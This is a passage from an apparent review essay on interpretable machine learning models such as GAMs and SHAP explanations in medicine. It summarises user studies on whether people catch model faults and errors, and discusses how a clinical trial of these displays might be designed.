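Nobody knows how many faults the Münster team missed, because the total is unknown. Kaur, Nori and colleagues avoided this difficulty in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) by planting problems themselves. In their non-clinical task, eleven data scientists at a large technology company examined a model that predicts from the 1994 US census whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six used InterpretML's GAM and its plots, and five used a boosted-tree model with SHAP.

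One problem the researchers planted closely resembles the filled-in PF ratios in MIMIC-II. They replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, so the predictions spiked at that age.

| Problem | Data scientists who noticed, of 11 |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education included as two features | 3 |
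| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| A model from 1994 applied to the present | 10 |
| Too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 |

Participants could tell that a model from 1994 may be out of date without seeing a plot, and the last problem tests judgement about small samples. They noticed the other four problems in 11 of 44 opportunities. This is a poor result, since a question directed them to the relevant feature each time and any sign of suspicion or confusion counted as noticing. One GAM user said of the spike at 38: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

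Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning, using the same data and models. Those who saw the GAM's plots read them more accurately than those who saw SHAP's, and found the work less demanding. This is useful evidence that a GAM is easier to read than a post hoc explanation, although the two groups looked at different models and no participant read the plots as a clinician.

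About half the participants saw displays with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. This group had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct names, and its GAM users ended up more sceptical than its SHAP users. But the group as a whole was no less willing to deploy the model. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of participants leaned towards deployment.

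Only 1.9% of participants could accurately explain the score on the vertical axis of a curve plot, and another 7.5% were partly correct. Almost half did not understand the score at all, and many of these mistook it for the prediction. These figures combine results for both tools, but a GAM's log odds are clearly part of the difficulty. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable* (2024) also reports a user study, and concludes that logistic models, which use the same scale, give "limited and misleading explanations". Software could avoid some of the confusion by showing a patient's probability with and without each contribution.

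In the survey, people with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on Titanic passenger data. The novices let the plots guide their exploration, while the experts formed hypotheses first and consulted the plots selectively. The novices scored slightly higher on a quiz about the model (81% against 74%). With so few people, that gap could easily be chance, but it is no evidence that a quiz can identify the more careful analysts.

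### Whether a clear model helps people catch its mistakes

A doctor using a finished model, unlike a reviewer, has to notice when the model is wrong about one patient. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments on this ability with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated the prices of New York flats.

All participants saw the same flats and the same predicted prices, which came from linear regression, the simplest kind of additive model. The researchers varied only whether they presented the model with two features or eight, and whether they showed or hid its workings.

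In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of each flat's price. The last two of the twelve flats were unusual, such as one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model made large errors on them. Participants who could see how the two-feature model worked were better at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow it more closely when doing so would have helped. Participants who saw a clear model corrected its large errors less than those who saw a black box.

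A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same results. In the third, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the clear model disappeared. In the fourth, participants made no estimate beforehand, and some were warned that the flat was unusual. Without the warning, people again corrected a clear model's errors less well, but with the warning there was no difference. The researchers suggest that the extra detail on the screen distracted people from the flat.

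The warning matters for GAMs because their curves cannot show that a combination of values is rare. A 726-square-foot flat with three bathrooms is unusual, although neither value is unusual by itself. Similarly, each of a patient's values can be common in the training data even if the data contain nobody like that patient. Hospital software could check for this and warn the doctor. It could also ask for the doctor's own estimate before showing the model's. Both ideas need testing on doctors, who know far more about their patients than these participants knew about New York flats.

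### Causal stories and exposed errors

Critics of explanations in medicine argue that people read them as causal whether or not the data justify it. The studies give this some support. The Münster team noticed that they tended to explain curves without clear evidence, and to rely more on the model when a curve was harder to interpret, assuming that the algorithm had found something real. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, one SHAP user explained the model's higher predictions for widowed people by saying they were more likely to inherit assets.

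Defenders of GAMs reply that the same plots expose errors, as they did with asthma. The PTT curves support this reply, as do the four data scientists who questioned the spike at 38. But an invented explanation can also stop someone from investigating a fault. The data scientist who said the spike "makes sense" did not look into it further, whereas the doctors who explained the asthma effect went on to ask what would happen if a hospital acted on it.

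How often readers catch a fault matters more than whether they ever do. That rate is unknown for Münster. In Kaur and colleagues' study, data scientists who mostly did not know the dataset caught its four problems about a quarter of the time. Doctors reviewing a familiar disease might do better. Automatic checks like the one in Liu and Yang's stroke experiment avoid the risk of a reader inventing an explanation for a fault, so a sensible review would run them first. Doctors would then sketch the curve they expect before seeing the fitted one, which would make it harder to invent a reason for a surprising shape.

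### From a correct reading to a healthier patient

Reading a model correctly helps a patient only if it leads to a better decision and that decision improves the outcome. In the studies of the Münster doctors and of people pricing flats, a correct reading did not guarantee a good decision.

Measuring users' trust in a model cannot replace measuring their decisions, because a display that raised trust in a faulty model would do harm. The eleven data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' first study trusted their tool about as much after using it as before, with average scores of 3.9 and 3.7, although most had missed most of the problems in the data.

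An accurate and readable model can also leave a doctor with little to act on. Lam, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Deployment Audit of Actionability and Equity in Severe Tooth Loss Prediction*, fitted an EBM without pair terms to survey data from 433,772 US adults. Its AUROC was 0.858 and stayed the same on people surveyed two years later. For each high-risk person, a program searched for up to three realistic changes, such as giving up smoking, that would bring the predicted risk below the cut-off. The program could not change features such as age, sex or income.

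The program found such a path for only about 11% of high-risk adults in the first survey and 10% in the later one. Most high-risk smokers therefore probably had no such path out of the group, though a reader might assume otherwise from a steep smoking curve. Even the paths it found are not treatment advice, because they show only how the prediction would change. The outcome was having already lost at least six teeth, which nobody can reverse.

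Searches found no trial of an additive model, though they may have missed one. They covered clinician experiments from 2025 and 2026, comparisons of glass-box models with post hoc explanations among clinicians, and prospective hospital use. Recent work tends to stop before a trial. Wang, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026), in *The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI*, fitted an EBM to records of 288 Aboriginal mothers in Western Australia to predict psychological distress around childbirth. They built a prototype dashboard that shows risk and protective factors, such as loneliness and family pride, as prompts for conversation. They say that only a prospective study can show whether the dashboard improves clinicians' confidence, mothers' trust or health.

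The model's AUROC of 0.934 is not an answer to that question. It is also probably too high, because the researchers chose the 20 inputs before splitting the data into training and test sets.

A trial could randomly assign hospital teams to one of three displays: a GAM's predicted risk alone, the same risk with the GAM's contributions, or a black box's predicted risk with SHAP values. The first two would show identical predictions, so comparing them would show whether seeing the contributions improves decisions. Comparing the second and third would show which complete system works better, but differences in accuracy could explain the result. The trial would need to record what doctors decided and what happened to their patients, including patients for whom the model was badly wrong. Detecting a difference in deaths might take thousands of patients, but a smaller study could measure whether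 doctors override the model when they should.
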